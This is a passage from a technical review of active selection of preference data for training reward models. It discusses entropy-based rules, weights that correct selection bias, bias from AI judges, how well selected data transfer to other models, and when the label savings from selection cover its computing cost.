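The standard deviations after the ± signs are large because collapses affect only some seeds. With three seeds, the figures for Beaver are about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce, so the difference between the rules there may be due to a single run. Active selection did not always prevent collapses. With Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and DeBERTa as the judge, accuracy fell by an average of 9.42 points with active selection and rose by 1.11 with random selection. Over all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six cases with random selection and three with active selection. This is weak evidence that active selection makes training more stable, because there are so few seeds.

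The result does not count against selection by epistemic uncertainty, because the active rule didn't measure it. The rule first chose the prompts with the highest output entropy, estimated by

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi(y_m \mid x)$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are responses that the policy $\pi$ generated for prompt $x$. This is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible responses. A request for a poem can have high entropy even if the reward model knows exactly which poems people like. From the chosen prompts, the rule then took the pairs with the largest gap between the two rewards, which are often the pairs whose winner is easiest to predict. Neither step measures disagreement between reward models or overlap between comparisons, so the experiments don't test BALD, BAL-PM or D-optimal design.

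Lin and colleagues tested a closely related rule, which did well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama-2. They suggest that labelling pairs with large gaps is useful early in training, when many of the predicted winners are wrong, but teaches the model little once most predictions are right.

The evidence on other rules is limited, but it does not change the practical conclusion that random selection from newly generated responses is a strong baseline. Developers should expect it to be hard to beat with a new rule.

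### Selected comparisons are a biased sample

Active selection picks unusual comparisons, so the labelled data no longer resemble the pool, and averages over them are misleading estimates of the pool average. Suppose 90% of a pool consists of ordinary comparisons with an average loss of 0.4, and 10% consists of unusual ones with an average loss of 0.9. The pool average is 0.45. If a selection rule takes half its batch from each group, the batch average is 0.65.

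Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that remove this bias. If a rule draws $M$ examples one at a time from a pool of $N$, and the $m$-th had a probability $q_m$ of being chosen at that step, its weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

Random selection gives every remaining example a probability of $1/(N-m+1)$, so all the weights are 1. When the batch is a small part of the pool, the weight is close to $1/(Nq_m)$. In the example, ordinary comparisons get a weight of 1.8 and unusual ones 0.2, which brings the average back to 0.45.

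The correction requires every example to have some chance of selection. A rule that always picks the highest-scoring examples gives most of the pool no chance, so no weights can fully correct its sample. Randomised rules such as PowerBALD avoid this problem, as does picking a small share of the examples at random.

Correcting the bias does not always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved linear regression, where a few unusual points can tilt the whole line. In small neural networks that classified images, the weights had little effect or made the models slightly worse. Their explanation is that overfitting makes the training loss too low, while selecting hard examples makes it too high, so the two errors partly cancel. A linear reward head resembles the regression case, but it can also overfit if it has thousands of features and few labels. An easy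 check is to train the reward model with and without the weights and compare the two on random test data.

From a Bayesian point of view, the bias may not exist. MacKay argued that how a rule chooses examples doesn't affect what their labels imply about the parameters. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this assumes a correct model.

The case for correction is much stronger for evaluation. Labelled examples chosen by a selection rule should not be used as an ordinary test set or to decide when to stop training, because they are not a representative sample. A random sample set aside before selection begins avoids this problem without weights.

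AI judges add another bias, which Du and colleagues studied on preference data. A judge's errors can cancel in a random sample but not in a selected one. Suppose a judge chooses the longer answer 10 percentage points too often on programming questions and 10 points too rarely in casual chat. If a random sample contains equal numbers of both, the average error is zero. If a selection rule takes 80% programming questions, the average error is 6 points in favour of long answers, and the reward model learns to value length too much.

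Du and colleagues address this by changing which comparisons the rule selects. Their reward model learns human preferences and the judge's bias together, from a mixture of human and AI labels. Some comparisons can't distinguish the two. If every long answer in the batch is also the kind the judge overrates, a preference for long answers could come from humans or from the judge's bias. Their rule therefore subtracts the information needed to estimate the judge's bias, and gives more weight to errors that would change the policy.

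Du and colleagues compared the full rule with a version that ignored the judge's bias, using 49,635 comparisons, 17 AI judges, 15 combinations of label budgets and 15 random splits of the data. The full rule reduced the policy shortfall by 29%, from 0.0028 to 0.0020, and did better on average in 14 of the 15 splits. Accuracy on human choices rose only from 58.21% to 58.27%. Adjusting for bias also requires earlier data with both human and AI labels, and they show that the simpler rule can be better when those data are scarce. Their reward model used only two features to represent human preferences, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a full-sized reward model.

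### When another model inherits the data

Developers often keep using preference labels after they replace the model used to choose which comparisons to label. Unlike a random sample, which does not depend on any model, the selected comparisons reflect the old model's uncertainty, and its successor may be uncertain about different ones.

Lowell and colleagues selected training data with one type of text classifier and then trained another type on that data. The selected data beat random data in only 37.5% of these cases, compared with 60.9% when the same model selected the data and learned from it. In named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in text), selected data consistently beat random data even after a change of model, though usually by at most one or two points.

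Those experiments predate the use of large pretrained models, and later results are mixed. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that BERT and ELECTRA, two pretrained language models of similar size, were not interchangeable for selecting data. By contrast, *Towards Efficient Active Learning in NLP via Pretrained Representations* (2024) used BERT's features to select data that worked well for RoBERTa, a closely related model. Selected data may transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways.

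Two recent experiments on preference data also suggest different conclusions. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that results depended little on which reward model selected the data, even across reward models of different sizes and families. The earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two versions of Gemma-2B needed different preference data, suggests the opposite. However, Lin and colleagues clustered the data by content, so the two versions had learned from different kinds of text before the test. The three preference datasets were also clusters rather than data chosen by a selection rule. The experiment therefore shows that models can need different data, but it didn't measure how often selected data fail to transfer.

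Even a small amount of training might affect which data a model selects. *Data-DPO* (2026) selected instruction data for a model that handles images and text. It tested replacing the selecting model with a copy trained on a random 5% of the data, and concluded that the copy's choices may not reflect what the original model needs. Instruction data aren't preferences, but many preference projects also select with a model that differs from the one they later train.

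The developer can use existing labels to test whether the advantage of selection transfers to other models. This means training two reward models from a different family, one on the selected labels and one on the random ones, and comparing them. If the selected labels no longer do better, their advantage lasts only while the developer uses the current model. Including some random labels in every batch would limit the loss when the model changes and provide data for future trials.

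### When label savings cover the cost of selection

Selection pays for itself when the labels it saves cost more than the extra computing and staff time. Suppose random labelling needs $N$ labels to reach the target score, and selection needs $SN$, where $S$ is the speed-up factor. Each label costs $c$, selecting it adds a computing cost of $g$, and setting up the system costs $F$. The net saving is

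$$(1-S)Nc - SNg - F$$

and selection breaks even when

$$N = \frac{F}{(1-S)c - Sg}$$

The timings in *Random Is Hard to Beat* give a rough value for $g$. Active selection added 172 seconds per cycle, or 2.7 seconds of GPU time per label if a cycle collects one batch of 64 labels. At an illustrative $4 per GPU-hour, $g$ is about $0.003. The other prices in the next table are also invented: $20,000 to set up the system, $5 for a human label and $0.01 for an AI label. The table shows how many labels random selection would have to use before active selection saved money.

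| Speed-up factor | Human labels at $5 | AI labels at $0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 5,900 | 3.4 million |
| 0.67 | 12,100 | 15 million |
| 0.95 | 81,000 | Never |
| 1.1 | Never | Never |

The twentyfold increase in computing time hardly matters for human labels, because a third of a cent is tiny compared with $5. This supports Lin and colleagues' argument that labels usually cost far more than selection. But the same computing time can cancel the saving when the labels come from an AI. Kath and colleagues found that only 57 of the 306 papers they reviewed reported computing requirements, so readers often can't compare the cost of selection with the saving.

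The speed-up factor is uncertain before a trial. If a rule has a 60% chance of a factor of 0.67 and a 40% chance of 1.1, its average factor is 0.84. The break-even point for human labels then rises from 12,100 to 25,400.

Waiting between batches can cost more than computing. BAL-PM saved roughly 12,000 labels on the Reddit pool, worth $60,000 at $5 each, or about $40,000 after the setup cost. But it used 75 batches. If labellers lost a day after each batch while the reward model retrained, at an illustrative $1,000 a day, the delays would cost $75,000 and selection would lose money. With six larger batches, the delays would cost $6,000, but BAL-PM might save fewer labels.
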